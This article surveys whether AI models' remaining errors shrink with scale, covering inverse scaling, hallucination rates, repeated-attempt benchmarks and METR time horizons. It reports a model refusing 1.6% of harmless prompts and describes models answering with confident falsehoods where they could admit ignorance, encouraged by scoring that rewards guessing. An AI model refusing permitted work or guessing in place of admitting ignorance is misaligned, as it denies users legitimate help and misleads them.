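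The answer key also has to be more accurate than the model. Three wrong answers in a key of 3,000 would make a perfect model score 99.9%, and even careful reviewers make mistakes more often than that. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with another team's on 100 mathematics questions that both had checked. The two teams disagreed on one, where an expert on the other team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Most existing benchmarks are too small or too noisy to show whether error keeps falling once accuracy passes 99%.

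## Whether larger models do worse on some of what remains

The overall error rate can keep falling as models grow, even while inverse scaling makes one type of error more common. But more of the same scaling cannot remove that type, and it gradually comes to account for most of the remaining errors. If larger models fail every question of a type that makes up 1% of a test, their score cannot exceed 99%. Once they fail only 0.1% of the other questions, about nine-tenths of their remaining errors are of that type.

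How much this matters depends on whether real errors behave this way, and whether they keep doing so as models grow further.

### A contest for tasks that get worse

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. They tested the entries on several series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, spanning about five orders of magnitude of training compute. Entrants had no access to some of these models, so they couldn't tune their questions to them. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize, and none met the standard for a higher one. On every winning task, people who checked a sample agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time, so faulty keys explain very little of the larger models' worse performance.

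McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example from the contest | What larger models tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| The training text contains human mistakes | Judge a valid argument of a kind people often misjudge | Reject it |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a question that contains "not" | Answer as if "not" were missing |
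| Correct examples in the prompt mislead | Judge a bet that was wise but lost, after examples in which every wise bet won | Call the bet unwise |

The task with "not" shows how accuracy can decline as models grow. In one question, the model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or "pigeon". The smallest models can't handle the format and choose more or less at random, so they get about half the questions right. Larger models associate beagles with dogs and wrongly choose "dog". In many model series, accuracy fell below 50% once training compute passed roughly 10²² operations. A model that also took account of the "not" would do well, so accuracy might rise again at some larger size.

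A good score from a small model may also mean very little. In the task about valid arguments, the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to zero. GPT-4, which the researchers added later, got nearly everything right.

### Curves that turn upward again

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding one solved example to the prompt made those four curves U-shaped or flat.

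The contest's rules made this more likely because they favored tasks on which performance was still falling at the largest model size available. A U-shaped curve also falls before it turns upward. Tasks on which performance had already begun to recover were less likely to win.

An upturn doesn't mean that a model has mastered the task. Wei and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest, and that on the questions with "not" even the best model was close to guessing. On the task with altered quotations, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Performance can also rise with scale and then fall. One contest task asked models to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contained an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. Models got better at this up to about 10²¹ operations and then worse, apparently because they had become better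 at following instructions, including the ones they should have ignored.

So a decline over the sizes tested so far is weak evidence about the next size up. The same is true of an improvement.

### Reasoning for longer

Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it write more reasoning before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). In one, the model reads about an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

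Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some runs they asked for a set amount. In others they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when it chose the length itself, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount. On logic puzzles, accuracy also declined clearly when models chose their own length, and results were mixed when they didn't. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the long answers could be a result of the error rather than its cause.

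The results for Claude Opus 4 are harder to dismiss, because its accuracy fell under both methods. Another task, predicting students' grades from their habits, gives some idea of what goes wrong. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

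These are mostly artificial questions designed to bring out the effect. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Inverse Scaling Prize tasks also showed little decline with longer reasoning, so the errors that grow with model size seem to differ from those that grow with reasoning.

Training can apparently change the second kind. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning made an untrained model's accuracy collapse, and ordinary reinforcement learning left it erratic. When the rewards also covered the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The study covers one kind of model and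 one set of tests, but in that case the decline came from the training rather than from reasoning itself.

### Whether long answers explain the reversals

The tests so far were mostly designed to induce errors. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five ordinary benchmarks. On 115 problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than five percentage points on average. The share ranged from 3.9% on a set of science and mathematics questions to 11.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

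Some problems would meet this definition by luck. Hakim lists only four models with 70 billion parameters or more, although the text refers to eleven. Suppose four large models each answer 85% of problems correctly, small models answer 70%, and errors fall at random. On 11% of the problems, at least two of the four large models will then be wrong, so their average will be 50% or lower, usually well below that of the small models. Real models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the true figure is probably lower than 11%. But the paper doesn't estimate it, so most of the 7.7% could be luck. The paper's significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare small and large models on problems chosen because the small models did better on them.

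Hakim attributes the reversals to large models giving long answers that lead them into mistakes. To test this, Hakim had seven models answer the 115 problems again with instructions to be brief. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. On GSM8K and the science and mathematics questions, the large models overtook the small ones.

There are three problems with this as evidence about length:

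- Large models had done unusually badly on these problems with one particular prompt. Almost any new prompt would bring their scores back up somewhat and the small models' down. A fair comparison needs a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity, and the experiment had none.
- On the multiple-choice tests, the brief prompt asked for the letter of the answer and the original didn't. The scoring program marked a reply wrong if it found no clear choice, so some of the gain may come from clearer formatting. Hakim checked 200 random replies and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly, but any misread replies would be concentrated in the problems that looked reversed.
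- Answers to reversed problems differed significantly in length from answers to normal ones only on BoolQ. That is also the one benchmark where brevity failed to narrow the gap, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

GSM8K supports the theory best, since both prompts asked for a worked solution. The large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead, but on just 13 problems. The experiment shows that large models' scores on these problems depend heavily on the prompt, so many of the failures are probably not missing abilities, but it doesn't establish that long answers caused the failures.

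### Reversals in models that read images

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues made a larger and more careful comparison in *On the Limits of Scale* (2026). They tested 19 open models that handle both pictures and text, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, and the researchers divided the questions into types such as jigsaw puzzles and organic chemistry.

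They then compared every smaller model with every larger one in the same family. For each type of question, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger got right. They called the result a reversal if it was at least five and the type had at least 20 questions. They found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In 5,000 comparisons, the larger model was ahead by at least five questions.

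On 1,162 questions about food chains, one InternVL model beat a larger one by 38 questions to 33. A fair coin tossed 71 times comes up heads at least 38 times in about a third of trials, so this result is not evidence of a real difference. On the jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 30 billion by 45 to 9. A fair coin tossed 54 times comes up heads at least 45 times in less than one in a million trials.

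Of the 375 reversals, 133 are significant at the usual 5% level when tested individually. But among 10,434 comparisons, many will pass that test by luck. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 16 reversals remain significant, compared with 2,478 of the larger models' leads. Some of the other 359 reversals are probably real too, since a strict correction also discards small true effects.

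The overlap between families is better evidence that chance doesn't explain all the reversals. Of the 222 eligible question types in the published tables, 76 had a reversal in InternVL, 54 in Qwen, 21 in Gemma and 20 in Molmo. If these had fallen at random, about four types would have had reversals in at least three of the four families, but thirteen did. The selection rule may explain part of the excess, because a lead of five is easier to reach on a type with many questions, whichever family is tested, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it.

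### What happens over larger differences in size

Few of these reversals are steady declines. Saxena and colleagues report that 87% of the 171 affected curves, each for one family and one type of question, go both up and down as models grow. The other 13% is 22 or 23 curves, and 20 of those must belong to Molmo 2, which has only two sizes, so any reversal in it counts as a steady decline. That leaves two or three steady declines in the other three families, which have more sizes. In those families, the largest model does worse than the smallest in nine of 666 comparisons. None of these nine cases is in InternVL, whose models range from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters.

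Differences in training and design account for some of the rest. Several of the larger models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored lower on jigsaws uses 3 billion, fewer than the model that outscored it. Reversals occurred in 239 of 8,214 comparisons (2.9%) when the larger model used at least twice as many parameters per token, and in 6.1% of the other comparisons. Qwen and InternVL also switch to a different image-processing component at certain sizes, though 271 of the 375 reversals are between models with the same type of component. Training data may differ as well, and the study couldn't separate its effect from that of size.

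Some of the most striking reversals resemble the beagle question. In one test, a model is shown two frames of a video and must say whether the camera moved left or right. When Saxena and colleagues repeated this test, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored 24.1%. Reversing all of the larger model's answers would have scored about 76%, so it seems to detect the movement but get the direction backwards, perhaps by reporting which way the objects moved instead of the camera. The larger model has more of the required ability than the smaller one, but a single confusion accounts for a large share of its errors.

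Asking both models to reason step by step removed many of the reversals. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. Of the 375 reversals, 96 still met the original rule, and in 101 the larger model was now ahead by at least five questions. The larger models also correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller ones had got right before. Part of the change came from the smaller models getting worse, as their accuracy fell in 251 cases, and some of the leads would probably have shrunk with any new prompt. Reversals remained most often on visually difficult questions. On BLINK, the benchmark with the jigsaws and video frames, 42.1% remained, compared with 7.6% on the main set of university-level questions.

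Most of these scores are far below the range where only the last few percent of errors remain. Even the best model got only 68.8% on BLINK. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, is an exception. InternVL's error rate on it fell from 15.9% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest, a gain of about one and a half nines, with no reversals in 840 comparisons. The absence of reversals is partly due to the rule, since a lead of five is hard to get when both models are nearly perfect. Still, in this case the last errors shrank with scale and no type of question visibly got worse.

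None of the three recent studies includes the leading closed models of late 2026. Saxena and colleagues used only open models, Hakim used almost only open models, and Gema and colleagues included closed models from 2025.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Leading models still differ widely in how often they give a false answer instead of admitting ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026 it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

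A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers were false. The denominator contains only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 400, it answers 236 wrongly, a rate of 59%, and declines 164. A second model answers 500 correctly. Of the other 500, it answers 20 wrongly, a rate of 4%, and declines 480. If a declined question counts as a failure, the first model has the lower error rate, 40% against 50%, but it gives almost twelve times as many wrong answers.

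The rate needn't fall as a model learns more, because it mainly reflects what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model gets 500 questions right, gets 250 wrong and declines 250. Its rate is 250 out of 500, or 50%. If a larger version correctly answers 200 of the declined questions and is otherwise the same, it still gets 250 wrong but declines only 50. Its rate is then 250 out of 300, or 83%, although it makes no more false statements than before.

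Training can directly change how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing, then guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore have very different error rates. Most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined have no such penalty, which gives developers a reason to let their models keep guessing.

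Training choices are the most plausible explanation for rates ranging from 4% to 59% among models near the top, but these figures can't prove it. The models also differ in what they know, and Artificial Analysis ran some at maximum effort and at least one at a lower setting. A proper test would train copies of one model with different penalties and compare their rates. If the explanation is right, the developer of a model with a rate near 59% could cut its false answers more than tenfold without teaching it any new facts, though the model would still leave those questions unanswered.

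## Whether the remaining mistakes are missing abilities or lapses

A model may get a question wrong because it lacks the ability to answer it or because of a lapse. A second try or a longer check will often catch a lapse, but developers have to change the model to add a missing ability.

The simplest way to tell a missing ability from a lapse is to ask the model the same question several times. A lapse is a failure on a question that the model answers correctly on other attempts. Failure on every attempt suggests a missing ability but doesn't prove one, because a model can have an ability and still not apply it to a particular question.

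On 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of this kind. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four closely related tasks, and 18 models each attempted every prompt six times.

### How Google's researchers chose the prompts

Kelly and colleagues began with elementary AI mistakes shared on social media. They sorted these by skill, such as counting objects or reordering letters, and wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each seed that changed the names, wording or picture but not the task, and kept only those that at least one model failed.

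In one family, every prompt shows a picture of coloured words. The seed asks for the colour of each word's second letter, and the variants ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant.

Four people, each working alone, tried each seed with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. The researchers kept the 251 families whose seed at least three of the four had solved. They then removed 115 of those for faults such as ambiguous pictures and wrong answers, so faulty questions were common even among new ones that specialists had written for the purpose.

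The scores don't estimate how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because they come from prompts that models of mid-2026 had already failed. But the requirement was loose. If each of the 20 attempts at a seed had only a 3% chance of a slip, nearly half of all seeds would have qualified by luck. The five models also included a small one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gets only about 65% of the final prompts right, so a prompt could qualify without being hard for any leading model.

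The people made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of the final seeds correctly. The rule of three in four raised that figure by removing the seeds they found hardest. On all 315 candidate seeds, they scored 80.3%. A reviewer attributed nearly all their errors to the people rather than the questions. For example, three of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Nine people scored a similar 83.7% on a different set of trick questions, according to Epoch AI's page *SimpleBench*. The leading models are therefore more accurate on these "easy" prompts than one person working quickly without help, though they fail on different ones. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and did well on counting objects, where models are weak.

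### Getting all 16 attempts right

The main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right when it tries each of a family's four prompts four times. Kelly and colleagues estimate pass^4 for each prompt from its six actual attempts, so six successes give 100%, five give 33%, four give 7%, and three or fewer give zero. They then multiply the results for the four prompts. A single wrong answer in a family's 24 attempts therefore cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

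The top five models get 96 to 98% of single attempts right, and they solve at least one prompt in every family. But they get all 16 attempts right only 80.5 to 92.4% of the time. The table's third column gives the result if every attempt had the same, independent chance of failing.

| Model | One attempt right | All 16 right if errors fell at random | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
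| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The measured scores are far higher than the random ones because errors cluster on a few prompts. Six failures on one prompt spoil one family, while six single failures spread across six families lower the score as much as losing four families.

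Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of the underlying ability, since they solve at least one prompt in essentially every family. This is a weak test of ability, because a model that always fails one of a family's four prompts and always solves the other three still counts as having solved the family.

### Failures that repeat

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half comes from lapses.

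The balance is very different for the best model. The published rates for GPT-6.2 Astra work out at 73 failures in 3,264 attempts, and 66 of those came from 11 prompts that it failed on all six attempts. Its lapses have almost disappeared, with only 7 failures on prompts it sometimes solved. Six failures don't prove that it can never solve a prompt, since a model with a 30% chance of success would still fail all six attempts about 12% of the time, but that is unlikely to happen on 11 prompts out of 544.

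Reasoning for longer seems to remove lapses but not persistent failures. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 94.9% of single attempts right at its low setting and 97.8% at the highest setting tested, but its chance of solving a prompt at least once in four attempts is 97.9% at both. The four-attempt figure for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, is almost the same, 98.0%, although it lapses more often.

Several other leading models also solve about 98% of prompts at least once in four attempts. The models may share a blind spot, or around ten of the prompts may have a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous picture. That error rate would be low compared with what researchers found when they cleaned older tests. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, it flagged only about 3% of wrong answers as possibly right. But that is an average over 18 models, most of which make many more genuine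 mistakes than the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the share could be much higher among Astra's few failures. Someone would have to look at the 11 prompts to find out.

A new release can fix some persistent failures. Claude Fable 5.1 had a 10.1% chance of failing all four attempts at a prompt, compared with 4.7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some failures are refusals or answers cut off by the length limit, which are neither lapses nor missing abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, although the prompts are harmless. Counting both kinds of failure as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

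### One prompt fails and its siblings don't

If a model couldn't do a task, it should fail all four prompts in the family, but this rarely happens. Among the top twelve models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure have exactly one failed prompt.

Kelly and colleagues also compared the family scores with the scores expected if failures on different prompts were independent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a 93.8% chance of getting all four attempts at a single prompt right. Raising that to the fourth power gives 77.4% for a whole family, and the measured score is 80.5%. For the top twelve models, the difference is between 1.9 and 7.8 percentage points, so failing one prompt barely predicts failing others in the same family. On the face of it, this favours the long-tail view.

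But different models tend to fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models fail, the worst prompt accounts for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models failed that prompt in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three prompts in a total of 11 of 324.

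The most likely way to reconcile the two results is that failures depend on details that differ within a family. 16% of failures involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped by another, such as one key in a bunch. If the keys overlap in only one of a family's four pictures, a model that is bad at separating overlapping objects will miscount them in that picture and count them correctly in the other three. The same weakness may also cause failures in families about arrows or reading text. Weak links between failures in the same family are therefore poor evidence that the failures have unrelated causes.

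A faulty variant would produce the same pattern, because most models would fail it and pass the other prompts from the same seed. The researchers checked the variants by hand, but the human accuracy figure covers only the seeds, so nobody knows how many people would correctly answer the variant that 15 models failed.

### Errors of perception

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The biggest causes are misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The 73% is partly due to 58% of the prompts including a picture, but those prompts also had about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as the others.

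"Perception" is a broad label, and misreading an arrow and missing a hidden key may have different causes. Checking whether such errors disappear together is one way to test whether they share a cause. The table compares the effects of more reasoning and of a new release on family scores.

| Change | Mathematical and symbolic tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low to high reasoning | 55.1% to 97.5% | 66.8% to 69.9% |
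| GPT-6.2 Astra, low to highest reasoning | 57.2% to 98.3% | 83.7% to 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 70.8% to 83.3% | 30.5% to 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5% to 98.3% | 73.9% to 90.2% |

More reasoning nearly eliminated the symbolic failures of the first two models, so most of those were lapses. Some smaller models work out the right result step by step and then write a different final answer, which is a clear lapse. More reasoning helped much less on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon improved by three points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 51 vision families and well within chance. Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9% when it reasoned for longer. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning further from that misreading may not help.

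New releases improved vision a good deal. Claude Fable's vision score doubled, while its score on reasoning and language rose only from 81.5% to 83.3%. Many perception errors therefore disappeared together, as they would if they shared a few causes, such as the way the model converts pictures into tokens. But the developers may have trained the newer model on many separate kinds of visual mistake, and Kelly and colleagues don't say what changed. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gain, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the prompts from scratch and still keep four-fifths of them private.

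Across all prompts, the family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between the two Claude models and from 83.4% to 92.4% between the two GPT models. The gains are smaller when measured in nines. The single-attempt error rate fell from 14.3% to 6.6% for Claude, about a third of a nine, and from 3.2% to 2.2% for GPT, about a sixth of a nine.

### Questions from students

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course at EPFL in Lausanne for questions that seem easy to people but that leading chatbots got wrong. They collected the questions in October 2025 and kept 235, including 108 with text only and 43 that ask about a picture. Models made four attempts at each of these.

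| Model and type of question | One attempt right | At least one of four right | Share of failures from questions failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text | 84.0% | 89.8% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 83.3% | 90.7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, pictures | 58.7% | 74.4% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, pictures | 66.9% | 76.7% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, GPT-5.5 failed 16.0% of attempts at text questions, and it failed 10.2% of the questions all four times, so those questions produced 64% of its failures. Persistent failures outnumber lapses for both models, on questions with or without pictures, though a model that fails a question four times might still get it right on a fifth attempt.

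Counting objects in pictures was again one of the hardest skills. No model scored above about 57% on it, though the test had only 21 counting questions. Larger models did not always do better. For example, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters scored 10 to 14 points lower than the 35-billion version on several kinds of reasoning, but these comparisons also used few questions.

Newer models generally did much better. On the picture questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9%. Some of that gain comes from how the students chose the questions. They picked ones that chatbots had just failed in October 2025, so a later model with the same overall ability but different weak spots would have scored higher. Santelmo and colleagues also had no human scores to confirm that the questions are easy.

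Santelmo and colleagues found an unusual kind of lapse in models given a tool for running code, which often wrote correct code but miscopied the text it was supposed to work on. With the tool, GPT-5.4's accuracy on text questions dropped from 78.9% to 73.6%.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 trick questions, asking each question ten times. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right on 80.3% of attempts and got 74 of the questions right all ten times. It failed about three-quarters of its attempts at the other 26, so most of its errors were also closer to persistent failures than to occasional slips. All eight models got the same ten questions right every time and the same three wrong every time.

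### Abilities that models have but don't apply

To look for an ability that a model has but never uses on a particular question, researchers change the question or give the model a hint, because repeating the same question can't reveal that ability.

In February 2026 someone asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions and asked 14 models each one ten times. In most of the questions, an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated condition. Individual models gave the right answer in 70.3 to 86.0% of attempts, but answered only 49.6 to 74.6% of the questions correctly all ten times.

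The models have presumably learned that washing a car requires the car to be there. To test whether they fail to use what they have learned, Li and colleagues added small hints, such as stressing the words "my car". Average accuracy was 59.2% without a hint and 74.5% with one, counting a question as correct only if all ten answers to it were right.

That 15-point gap probably exaggerates the effect. The 14 models' percentages are all consistent with a set of only 37 hinted questions, while the group without hints is much larger and seems to include different and harder items. The average was already 69.2% on the basic scenarios used to make the hinted versions, which would leave a gain of about five points. In a separate test that used the same questions throughout, asking models to list the necessary conditions before answering raised GPT-5.4 from 81.7% to 88.0% and Llama 4 Scout from 70.3%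 to 79.3% on single attempts, but did not improve the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three.

Li and colleagues also found that a right answer doesn't always show ability. They wrote versions of the questions without the hidden condition, for instance by replacing a 500-pound safe that someone wants to move upstairs with a desk lamp. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these. Those models had apparently got some of the original questions right by favouring the more laborious option, such as hiring movers, whether or not it was needed.

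*Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which planted errors in models' reasoning, gives another example of an unused ability. On average, the models failed to correct an error 64.5% of the time when it appeared to be their own, but they reliably fixed the same error when it came from someone else. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently recognise the mistakes already.

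Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the numbers in a short puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice. GPT-4 was right in almost all of 60 attempts with one pair of numbers, but almost always wrong with another.

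To find out what was missing, Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many girls there are in the same family, which takes the same sum and has the same answer. Models that had nearly always failed the original question did well on this one. They could read the numbers, add them and include Alice among the girls, but they didn't reliably identify that the question about the brother required the same steps.

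GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the accuracy of two later reasoning models in the study, o1-preview and o3-mini, varied much less with the numbers in the puzzle. The study's training experiments test more directly whether errors need separate repairs. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that puzzle, but the training helped little with a very similar puzzle that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob, on which the model still did badly.

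More general training helped more widely. Several models with 32 billion parameters were trained on worked solutions to other problems, and all but one averaged between 30 and 60% on three related puzzles. Much larger models without such training stayed well below 20%. The trained models' accuracy still varied widely when the numbers changed, so the training improved their scores but did not make them reliable.

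## Whether reliability rises with ability on long tasks

On a long task, gaining an ability and removing errors can be the same thing. If a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, a model can learn to finish it only by making fewer mistakes per step. If models complete steadily longer tasks, that would then be evidence that their last few percent of errors are also disappearing, at least on the small steps in those tasks.

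### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right with probability p^n.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically zero | 7 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 |

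Adding a nine to a model's per-step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the task it can finish half the time about ten times as long. That improvement is less than one percentage point, but it raises the chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

The formula underestimates how often agents finish long tasks if they notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine mistakes in ten, for instance because a program crashes and the agent reads the error message. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and the agent finishes 100 steps 90% of the time. In the 2025 experiment with planted errors, models failed to correct 64.5% of the mistakes that appeared to be their own. At that rate, an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong would finish 100 steps about 52% of the time. A model can therefore complete longer tasks by getting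 better at repairing its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often.

Steps are often not independent either. An agent that misreads the specification at the start will get most of what follows wrong, however careful it is later.

### Tasks measured in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays professionals to attempt them and times their work. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model works. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems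 also doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems could be split among many workers.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, based on corrections listed in METR's March 2026 note on its methods. These numbers are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. She explains that the estimate is uncertain because the models have nearly saturated METR's tasks.

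When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Opus 4.6 is therefore one of the last models for which these tasks give a usable pair of figures. Several newer generations have followed it.

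### Three curves for the same data

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with an explanation attached. On Ord's model, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human time however far it has got:

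success rate = 2^(−t/h)

This is p^n with n counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's original study, the 80% horizon was about 25% as long, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

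In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. It has one more parameter, the shape k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant. According to Ord, k is around 0.6 for most models and hasn't changed much as they improved. The curve's other parameter improved instead, which lowers the hazard by the same factor at every point in the task.

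A declining hazard might mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it can also arise without recovery if some tasks are harder than others. Ord pointed out in 2025 that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the hazard on each task is constant. At the start, the average risk of failure is about 35% per hour. After ten hours, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining attempts are on easy ones, and the risk is about 0.8% per hour. The curve for success on repeated attempts flattens for the same reason.

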